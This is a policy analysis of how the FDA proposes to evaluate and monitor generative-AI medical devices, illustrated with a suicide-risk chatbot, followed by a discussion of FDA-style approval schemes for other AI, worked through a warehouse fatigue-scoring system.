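### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The FDA's proposed method is modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgement on a sample of cases, then watch them practise. A chatbot that accepts any message likewise cannot be tested on every possible conversation. Patricia Areán, a psychologist who had suggested credentialing as a model at the 2025 meeting, also proposed reviewing transcripts and simulated conversations.

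The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the software through large sets of prepared tests without patients. Makers would have to test the finished product, including its instructions and safety filters, not only the general-purpose model inside it. The paper proposes ten elements, and makers would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. The right-hand column gives a possible test of each element for the suicide-risk chatbot.

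| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger and escalating | How many messages it takes to notice a crisis that develops gradually |
| Staying within its purpose | Whether a persistent user can talk it into acting as a therapist |
| Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | How it handles an ambiguous remark about "not being around" |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether its questions follow current guidelines on suicide risk |
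| Gathering information | Whether it asks about a plan before deciding |
| Working with numbers | Whether it adds up a depression questionnaire correctly |
| Communication | Whether people who read poorly understand what to do |
| Robustness | Whether it gives the same answer when the same message is repeated or reworded |
| Performance in subgroups | Whether it misses more cases in some dialects or age groups |
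| Acting as an agent | Whether it waits for human approval before requesting a visit |

Robustness needs particular attention because a generative model can answer the same message differently each time. If the chatbot recognizes a certain suicidal message in nine runs out of ten, a maker that tests the message once will probably record a success, even though one in ten people who send it will get the wrong reply.

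Makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance, and graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the underlying model's developer. Another language model could grade the answers if it met the same conditions. Using a model would make it affordable to grade tens of thousands of conversations, but two models trained on similar text may overlook the same indirect expressions of despair. Clinicians would need to check a sample of the grades, including some on which the two models agree.

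Another weakness of public benchmarks, which the paper acknowledges, is that a model may have seen the test questions in training. A high score would then show only that the model had memorized them. Independent organizations could keep the test conversations secret, and the FDA asks whether outside parties should maintain such collections.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests the software in more realistic conditions. The paper lists five approaches in rising order of rigour and exposure to patients, and says not every product would need the last. All five could apply to the chatbot, and each would test something different.

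In a retrospective evaluation, investigators would run the software on old conversations. This costs little, and the records may show who later came to harm. But the chatbot did not ask the questions in those conversations. If a counsellor drew out a suicidal plan in the tenth message, the test can show whether the chatbot recognizes the plan once stated, but not whether its own questions would have revealed it.

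Shadow deployment means running the software without showing its output to the treating clinicians, as a hospital can do with a new sepsis alert. The software could, for example, read messages between patients and their therapists for several months. If its output suggested that a patient was in danger and the therapist had not noticed, investigators could hardly ignore it, so the study would need a separate clinician who sees the warnings and can act on them.

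Standardized patients are actors trained to present the same case the same way each time. They can hold long, high-risk conversations with the chatbot without putting anyone in danger, and different actors can play the same case in different dialects. They are probably the best test of whether the chatbot asks the right questions. But real people often hide suicidal thoughts more thoroughly than a script would allow, so tests with actors could make the chatbot appear better at detecting them than it is.

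In the fourth approach, clinicians would judge real cases and investigators would compare their judgements with the chatbot's. Where no single answer is correct, the standard could be a panel's consensus or a typical clinician's performance. As with depression, clinicians may disagree, and their consensus can also be wrong about who is in danger.

The last approach is a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial, that follows patients as they use the chatbot. A trial large enough to detect a reduction in suicides would be impractical for most companies. A smaller trial could measure whether people the chatbot warned contacted a crisis service, and whether follow-up interviews found people in danger whom it had missed. For a product this close to the top corner of the grid, standardized patients followed by a supervised prospective study seem a reasonable minimum. In *Regulating a Moving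 Target*, Lenz (2026) comments that the five methods are reasonable and have precedents among other devices, but sample sizes will be hard to settle.

### When the supplier changes the model

Most companies that build such a chatbot will use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model developed by another company, and will often access it over the internet. The supplier may update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine, and this could change how the chatbot responds to patients even though its maker has changed nothing. For example, an update meant to make the model less preachy could also make it slower to recommend a crisis line.

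The FDA's existing rules on modifications assume that the device maker decides what to change. A predetermined change control plan is also a poor fit for a company that uses a supplier's model. Hogan Lovells reports that at the November meeting, the agency stressed that a plan must define how far a model's parameters may shift without a new submission. The company cannot promise that its supplier will stay within those limits, and it may never learn what changed.

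The discussion paper asks how makers should detect such updates and respond to them. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A maker could require the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available while the maker tests the new one. It could also run a fixed set of test conversations every night, as Innolitics proposed in 2024. If 1,000 of those conversations involved a person at risk, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would be far larger than chance variation, so the maker would probably notice by morning. The chatbot could then go back to the old version, or pass every worrying conversation to a person until the maker fixed the problem.

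Both measures need the supplier's cooperation, but keeping an old version running costs the supplier money, and a small medical customer has little bargaining power. To address this, the FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, through which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model, such as where the training data came from, known failures in healthcare and commitments to notify customers of updates. With the supplier's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any use and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

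With a master file, ten companies that use the same model would not each have to document it. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this information. A supplier that earns little from medical products may prefer to forbid medical use in its terms of service. The agency could make the file more attractive by promising quicker reviews of products whose supplier has one, or make it unavoidable by refusing high-risk products whose supplier will not commit to giving notice of updates.

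### Less proof before release, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring. Manufacturers would periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. MedTech Dive reported that manufacturers would be responsible for this monitoring, although hospitals, clinicians and insurers might also have a role.

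Innolitics, the consultancy that proposed the same exchange for products like Kintsugi's, strongly favours it. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of a product in one group of people, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues while the product is in use and reveals failures that nobody predicted. Kintsugi's closure shows that the worry about cost is real.

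The uncertainty the FDA accepts for the suicide-risk chatbot can be expressed as a number of missed cases. The table compares a small and a large pre-release study, each with a measured sensitivity of 90%, and assumes the same 150 people at risk each week.

| People at risk in the study | Detected | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | People missed each week after release |
|---|---|---|---|
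| 30 | 27 | 73% to 98% | 3 to 40 |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% | 10 to 21 |

The small study would not let the FDA tell a product that misses 3 people a week from one that misses 40. Accepting a small study in exchange for monitoring is reasonable only if the monitoring would soon show which kind of product it is.

Repeating the benchmarks, like retesting IDx-DR on its original images, can show whether the software has changed, but not whether real users express despair in ways the benchmarks' designers did not think of. Reviewing real conversations can reveal that, but it is slow. If the software's sensitivity were 90%, clinicians reading 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a week, one per user, would find a missed case about once every seven weeks.

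If sensitivity fell to 70%, reviewers would find a missed case about every two weeks. After ten weeks and 10,000 conversations, they would expect to have found 4.5 missed cases, compared with 1.5 if sensitivity had not changed. A rule that raised an alarm at five missed cases would detect the fall less than half the time, and over those ten weeks the chatbot would have missed 300 more people than it would have without the fall. Reading the conversations at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

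Makers could improve these odds by using a second model to pick out worrying conversations for the clinicians. The FDA asks whether automated supervisors could do part of the monitoring, and they could probably find obvious misses. Cases that both models overlook would still turn up only in the random sample. Even a perfect reading of the conversations would not show what happened to users afterwards. A user who has died and one who has lost interest both stop writing, and makers could distinguish them only by linking to medical or death records.

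The trade makes much more sense for software whose errors do little harm and show up quickly, such as the adviser on poison ivy, whose users will notice within days if the cream does not help. A better version of the trade for the chatbot would limit how many people are exposed while the uncertainty lasts. The maker could start with 500 patients and, like Therabot's team, have a clinician read every conversation. It could then add patients and reduce the reading as evidence accumulated. This resembles the stepwise approach the advisory committee recommended. It would cost less than a large trial before release, though probably more than Innolitics has in mind.

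The arrangement would also need a regulator willing to stop the expansion if results were bad. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority. She also says that FDA guidance already allows data collected after a product goes on sale to fill some gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, but that in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept this. One reason may be that withdrawing a product patients already use is harder than refusing to approve it.

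### What industry, clinicians and patient groups want

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments, with competing views. The table compares some of the main positions. The positions of patient and consumer groups come from their testimony at the November 2025 meeting, which preceded the discussion paper.

| | Industry | Hospitals and doctors | Patient and consumer groups |
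|---|---|---|---|
| Who | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Provider groups, including the American Hospital Association | Public Citizen, NCHR, Generation Patient |
| Main request | Clear criteria, and requirements that rise gradually with risk | Makers should be responsible for safety and performance | Randomized trials before authorization |
| Use by patients | Should not count as riskier in itself | Existing device rules do not fully cover drift and invented output | No over-the-counter products for major depression; regulate AI companions |
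| Class and route | The grid should not decide either | Risk-based oversight | Highest class by default; 510(k) is unsuitable |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but objects that they do not give makers or reviewers a consistent way to place a product. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, wants worked examples. It also warns that if small differences in description lead to large differences in requirements, companies will design their products around the boundary. WHOOP's changes to its blood pressure display suggest the warning is sound.

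The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to general claims of "competency". For the chatbot, that would mean measuring how well it recognizes when escalation is needed and stating where it is unreliable. This is a useful correction because a chatbot that is poor at recognizing danger should fail, however polite it is, and an average over ten elements could hide that failure.

The Chamber's argument about patients helps makers less than it may seem to. The Chamber says the FDA should consider how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it and how urgent the situation is. That is a better test than asking only who the user is, but under it a chatbot that advises a suicidal person is high-risk, because no clinician sees its answer before the person acts on it.

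Hospitals and doctors worry about being left with the responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups want the FDA to hold makers responsible because makers are best placed to evaluate their products. The American Hospital Association sent recommendations on the final day (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In an earlier letter quoted by ASHE, the association had named bias, hallucinations and drift as problems that device rules do not yet fully address. The American Medical Association also called for risk-based oversight.

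At the 2025 meeting, Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that organizations deploying these tools now usually bear the liability, because technology companies have nothing equivalent to malpractice insurance. Makers should be answerable for how accurately the chatbot recognizes danger, since a clinic cannot inspect the model or run thousands of tests. But the clinic, not the maker, controls which patients get the chatbot and who answers a warning at night. A maker could require a minimum level of staffing as a condition of sale. One speaker at the meeting said regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

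Consumer groups ask for the most evidence. Abrams wants well-powered randomized trials against strong alternatives and the highest risk class as the default, and cites pulse oximeters as a warning against testing on too narrow a range of people. Trials are a fair demand for a chatbot that claims to treat depression, because its benefit is uncertain and a trial of a few hundred patients can detect it. Thousands of simulated conversations would be more informative than a trial for finding the rare cases in which a chatbot misses suicide risk. Two MIT researchers, Celi and Hilel, asked the FDA to require makers to open their systems to outside testers, who could simulate crises without using any patient's data. Outside testing would cost makers little and would not rely on their own results.

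### The TEMPO pilot

In the discussion paper, the FDA only asks about accepting less proof before release, but it has already begun to do so on a small scale through a pilot programme called TEMPO. The programme lets selected makers supply digital health devices without authorization while they collect data. It is tied to ACCESS, a payment model under which Medicare makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety.

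FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* says a maker can ask the agency not to enforce several requirements:

- authorization before the product is marketed
- the special permission normally needed to study an unauthorized device
- the rules on informed consent and on review by an ethics board
- parts of the quality system rules, although the FDA generally expects participants to comply with these

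The waiver covers only care under ACCESS. A maker that sold the same product elsewhere for the same purpose would still need authorization.

In return, the FDA expects the maker to have a plan for reducing risks and for collecting and analysing data on how the product performs in real use. It also suggests that the maker propose performance goals and a statistical plan, and report perhaps every six months on harms, new risks and progress. Participants must eventually use the data they collect to apply for authorization. Before admitting a product, the agency wants data showing that it is adequately safe, and a reasonable expectation that patients could benefit. The second requirement is well below the usual standard for effectiveness.

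The FDA expects to admit up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, including behavioural health. The makers must be based in the United States, and their products must work alongside clinician-supervised treatment. The agency began accepting expressions of interest on 2 January 2026 and sent follow-up questions to some makers from March. Its page on the pilot does not name any participants, so patients and outside researchers cannot learn from it which unauthorized products are in use.

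Products with a potential for serious risk to patients are not eligible. That seems to rule out a chatbot meant to detect suicide risk. A chatbot that treats mild depression might qualify, but some of its users will become suicidal, and it will have to recognize them whether or not its maker claims it can. The FDA could address this by requiring every participant in behavioural health to report missed crises immediately rather than in a six-monthly summary.

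The FDA's page also does not explain what happens if results are poor. The agency could presumably end the waiver, since it is enforcement discretion, and a product with bad data should fail when its maker applies for authorization. But the page gives no threshold for stopping early and no common deadline for applying, because the FDA will discuss timing with each maker. A maker with disappointing results would have an incentive to ask for more time. The agency could prevent this by agreeing on a stopping rule with each participant before the first patient starts. For example, recruitment could end if the upper limit of the confidence interval for sensitivity falls below the goal. The agency would also need to decide who looks after patients who rely on a product when its waiver ends.

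## Proposals for FDA-style approval of AI outside medicine

The FDA's pilot and its plans for generative devices cover only products with a medical purpose. Software that scores warehouse workers for fatigue usually has no such purpose, so a US company can sell it without showing any regulator that it works. Since 2017, lawyers, research institutes and members of Congress have proposed requiring approval for other kinds of AI.

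### Who would approve what

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a central federal agency that would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, and leave most of them alone. The agency could require approval before sale for the most opaque and dangerous algorithms, and limit that approval to a stated use. For example, it might approve driving software only for highways and penalize anyone who used it elsewhere. US device law places most duties on makers, so penalties for users would be a significant addition.

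The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and concluded that foundation models are at least as complex and novel as class III medical devices. It recommended an approval gate for these general-purpose models and a second gate for high-risk products built on them. Each sector's existing agencies would review the products.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) took no position on creating a new agency. It argued that FDA-style review best suits finished applications, because nobody can test a general model for every use. For software that infers a person's condition, reviewing the application is also more useful than reviewing the underlying model. The same vision model could be part of both a fatigue monitor and a shop's security camera, but only the fatigue monitor can be tested for how accurately it detects tiredness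 in workers.

Politicians took up the idea in 2026, mainly because of fears about the most capable models. In May the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said companies might have to wait to release such models until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A guest on a Lawfare podcast that month discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make such vetting mandatory. The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary process. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the next day.

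The process soon looked less voluntary. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic shut the models down for weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three main bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require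 Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a stricter bill that would require a permit even to work on advanced AI.

| Proposal | What would need approval | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tutt | The most opaque and dangerous algorithms, for a stated use | A new central agency |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Foundation models, and high-risk products built on them | An AI regulator for models, existing agencies for products |
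| AI Now Institute | Finished applications are the best fit | Left open |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The two bills in the table would probably not affect a small model that scores tiredness, however many people lost pay because of it.

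### Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce

If a company's fatigue detector misses half of exhausted workers, the company can avoid disclosing this and losing sales by never testing the detector. An approval requirement reverses this incentive, because the company cannot sell the product without test results. The requirement is also harder to ignore than a fine, which the AI Now Institute says large technology companies can treat as a routine expense.

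The history of drug regulation supports the argument. Tutt recounts that in 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous antifreeze chemical without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and Congress introduced premarket review the next year. But the law did not specify which tests companies had to run. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide. It was already promoting the drug for nausea in pregnancy but had not tested whether it was safe or effective for that use. The FDA delayed approval because the evidence did not support the company's claims, and in the meantime doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that drugs are effective as well as safe.

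Proof that a product works is especially important for software that cannot injure anyone directly. A fatigue detector that produced random scores would pass any test for electric shocks or skin burns. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, might not expose the flaw either. The AI Now Institute points out that red-teaming looks for weaknesses and does not establish that a system does what its maker claims.

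The FDA has cleared many AI devices through 510(k) with no published clinical study, which shows that approval produces only the evidence the regulator requires. A law requiring approval for other kinds of AI would therefore need to set minimum requirements for testing and publication.

Approval rules for AI might also need to be stricter than drug law, because doctors and insurers help regulators screen out poor drugs. Doctors must act in their patients' interest and can refuse to prescribe a poor drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The AI Now Institute notes that AI has few equivalent checks, and that the "user" who buys a system is often more powerful than the people it assesses. For example, an employer might be satisfied with a fatigue detector that misses most tired workers, since it would rarely interrupt work.

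### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which the law requires a minimum of experiments on a product and the government grants a licence based at least partly on the results. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval regulation for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), uses a similar definition and cites the US drug and aviation regulators as successful examples. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple version of approval regulation would suit frontier models. The table applies their four doubts to a frontier model and to a fatigue score for warehouse workers.

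| Doubt | Frontier model | Fatigue score |
|---|---|---|
| The product is hard to define | People use one model for thousands of purposes | It makes one inference about one group, though each update creates a new version |
| Nobody can list the possible harms or estimate their probability | People may discover dangerous uses after release | A study can count missed cases and false alarms, but not predict everything managers will do with the scores |
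| Harm can spread | A copied model can endanger people far from the original buyer | Most harm falls on the worker or nearby colleagues, unless employers share scores |
| Many parties are involved | Developers, cloud companies and makers of other products all affect the result | A sensor maker, a software company and an employer all affect the result |

The first three doubts are much weaker for the fatigue score. The fourth still applies because an employer could ruin an accurate system by changing its cut-off. The law could deal with this by making the company that sells the finished score responsible for its accuracy and the employer responsible for using it as approved.

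A narrow purpose does not guarantee that a trial is practical, because the harm may be too rare to measure. One of Tutt's sample standards would require 95% confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If fatal accidents occur independently at a constant rate, and the test cars have none at all, the distance needed is:

−ln(0.05) / 1.13 × 100 million miles = 265 million miles

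Few makers could drive that far before their first sale. A fatigue score could be wrong several times a day in a single warehouse, so a study lasting weeks could measure its errors.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for frontier models. They argue that regulators can learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods. Regulating narrow systems would be a sensible way to gain that experience.

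### The costs of approval

Critics of the FDA emphasize the harm to people who have to wait for useful products. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the agency approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Experts estimate that delays to this and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when an approved drug causes harm, but rarely when a delay does. The article adds that drugs typically take 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months.

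The 10 to 15 years include discovering and developing the drug, so they do not show how long a regulator would take to review software. The FDA granted the request for IDx-DR, the eye-disease test, in 89 days. Researchers can estimate the deaths from delaying propranolol only because trials have shown that such drugs save lives. Without similar evidence for a fatigue score, nobody knows whether delaying it is harmful. Kintsugi is a better warning, because the company ran out of money after years of consulting the FDA about its depression test. A new regulator should have deadlines for giving advice as well as for making decisions.

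Approval may also favour large companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory vetting would harm competition while adding little security. Lighter requirements would help small companies but leave the people their products assess with less protection. Making the evidence cheaper would be better. A public laboratory could collect sensor data from tired and alert workers once, then test every company's software on it. A small company could then prove that its product is better to buyers who might otherwise choose a familiar brand.

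Industry can also gain influence over the agency that regulates it. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and that the agency regularly waived the rule excluding them. The FDA also relies on fees from the companies it reviews and has to account to them for its budget, which the AI Now Institute thinks gives the companies leverage. The Ada Lovelace Institute still recommends mandatory fees, because an underfunded regulator cannot be independent either. Congress could set the fees by a fixed formula and give the companies no say in how the agency spends them.

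The Cato Institute worries more that politicians could use approval to punish companies they dislike. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but concedes that a formal process offers technical reasons for decisions, appeals and some predictability, which the White House's current approach lacks. This is a good argument for writing the tests and the grounds for refusal into law.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Even the FDA, with about 18,000 employees, lost many of its AI specialists in 2025. Tutt argues that a central agency could pool scarce talent better than ten agencies or fifty states. But judging a fatigue detector requires as much knowledge of sleep and warehouse work as of machine learning. A central laboratory could run the technical tests while an agency with workplace expertise decides whether the results are good enough.

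A company could use its approval as a defence when someone sues. The AI Now Institute points out that drug companies remain liable for harm after approval, and that lawsuits can uncover further evidence. But for medical devices, the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims for damages under state law. A new law would therefore need to state that approval is no defence. If it also required publication of the test results, an injured worker would have better evidence than most do now.

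Out of Control also raises the objection that requiring approval for software that generates speech could be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The objection is weaker for a product whose only output is a score that triggers a decision about a worker. The AI Now Institute suggests that controlling the sale of a product may be legally safer than controlling its marketing.

### A fatigue score for warehouse workers

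Suppose a company wants to sell a system that scores warehouse workers for exhaustion. The system uses the time between package scans and data from a wristband that records movement and pulse.

The approval would begin with an intended use, such as estimating once an hour whether an adult worker's reactions have become dangerously slow and offering a 20-minute paid break to anyone flagged. Managers would see how many breaks each shift needed but no individual scores. Employers could not use the scores for pay, discipline or hiring, and would face a penalty of the kind Tutt proposes if they did.

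This intended use refers to slow reactions because exhaustion, which can mean sleepiness, sore muscles or both, has no accepted test. A three-minute reaction test would be a reasonable reference standard for the narrower claim. A worker would count as a case if their reactions were slower, by a margin fixed in advance, than their own average measured after two days off. Some workers might respond slowly on purpose to get a break, so everyone who took the test would get one.

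An outside laboratory would run the trial and hold the data, with the system's scores hidden from workers and managers. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, the number of cases needed is:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246

If 20% of workers have slow reactions late in a long shift, testing 1,230 workers once each would produce 246 cases. Also testing each worker when rested would bring the total testing time to about 123 hours. Recruitment and analysis would add to the cost, but the study would probably still cost far less than a multi-stage clinical trial.

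The standard for false alarms would need to be stricter than 95% specificity. At that level, a worker who stayed alert through an eight-hour shift would get 0.4 false alarms on average, or two in a five-day week. Limiting false alarms to one in 20 shifts would require a specificity of about 99.4%. A system exactly at that limit would wrongly flag only about six of the trial's 984 alert workers, too few to rule out a rate twice as high. The laboratory would need a few thousand more tests, spread across ordinary shifts.

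Accuracy alone would not show that the system helps. In a second trial, the laboratory could randomly assign warehouses either to use the system or to give workers the same total break time on a fixed schedule. If workers in both groups reacted equally well at the end of their shifts, employers could schedule longer breaks without making anyone wear a sensor.

The trial would also have to compare results by age, sex, skin tone and disability. Estimating sensitivity to within 10 percentage points in any one group takes about 62 cases, so the laboratory would need to recruit extra people from smaller groups. The regulator should set a pass mark that limits differences in error rates between groups. Tutt's sample standard for job-screening software, which is based on a US hiring guideline, would be a poor model because it allows one group's share of favoured applicants to be up to 20% lower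 than another's. Suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of alert workers in one group and 20% in another. The shares left unflagged are 95% and 80%, a shortfall of about 16%, so the system would pass despite a false alarm rate four times as high in the second group.

After approval, each worker could take one reaction test a month at a random time, whatever score the AI gave them. If 5% of tests showed slow reactions, an employer with 2,000 workers would confirm 100 cases a month. As with the sepsis alerts, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 137 cases, which this employer would collect in about six weeks. A warehouse with 200 workers would need 14 months, so the maker would have to pool results from its customers. Workers would also need somewhere to report misuse, such as the AI ombudsman that the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests.

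The licence would state in advance when the maker must withdraw the product. If the minimum sensitivity were 70%, the regulator could stop new sales after two months of results below that level. It could withdraw the product from existing customers once the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell below 70%. With 100 cases, that would happen at a measured sensitivity of about 60%. Employers would then have to provide scheduled breaks so that workers still got rest without the software.

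Hardly any of this has a responsible federal agency in the United States today, assuming that the maker makes no medical claims.

| Step | Present federal responsibility |
|---|---|
| Stating the intended use | None before sale; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims |
| Choosing a reference standard | None |
| Running the trials | None; the FTC can ask for the evidence behind advertised claims |
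| Testing different groups | None before sale; discrimination law covers the employer's decisions |
| Monitoring accuracy | None; employers must record many injuries, but not the software's errors |
| Withdrawing an inaccurate product | None for poor accuracy alone |

The EU has filled part of this gap. Its ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover fatigue, but the AI Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance as high-risk, a category that would probably include this one. From December 2027, its maker would have much the same duties as makers of lawful emotion recognition systems. Those duties again do not include meeting a minimum accuracy.

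In the United States, the natural candidate to regulate fatigue scoring at work is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which already inspects warehouses. It mainly has authority over employers, but that may be enough. When employers must provide respirators, its rules allow only models that a federal research institute has certified. A similar rule for fatigue scores would let companies sell untested systems but forbid employers to use them on their workers.
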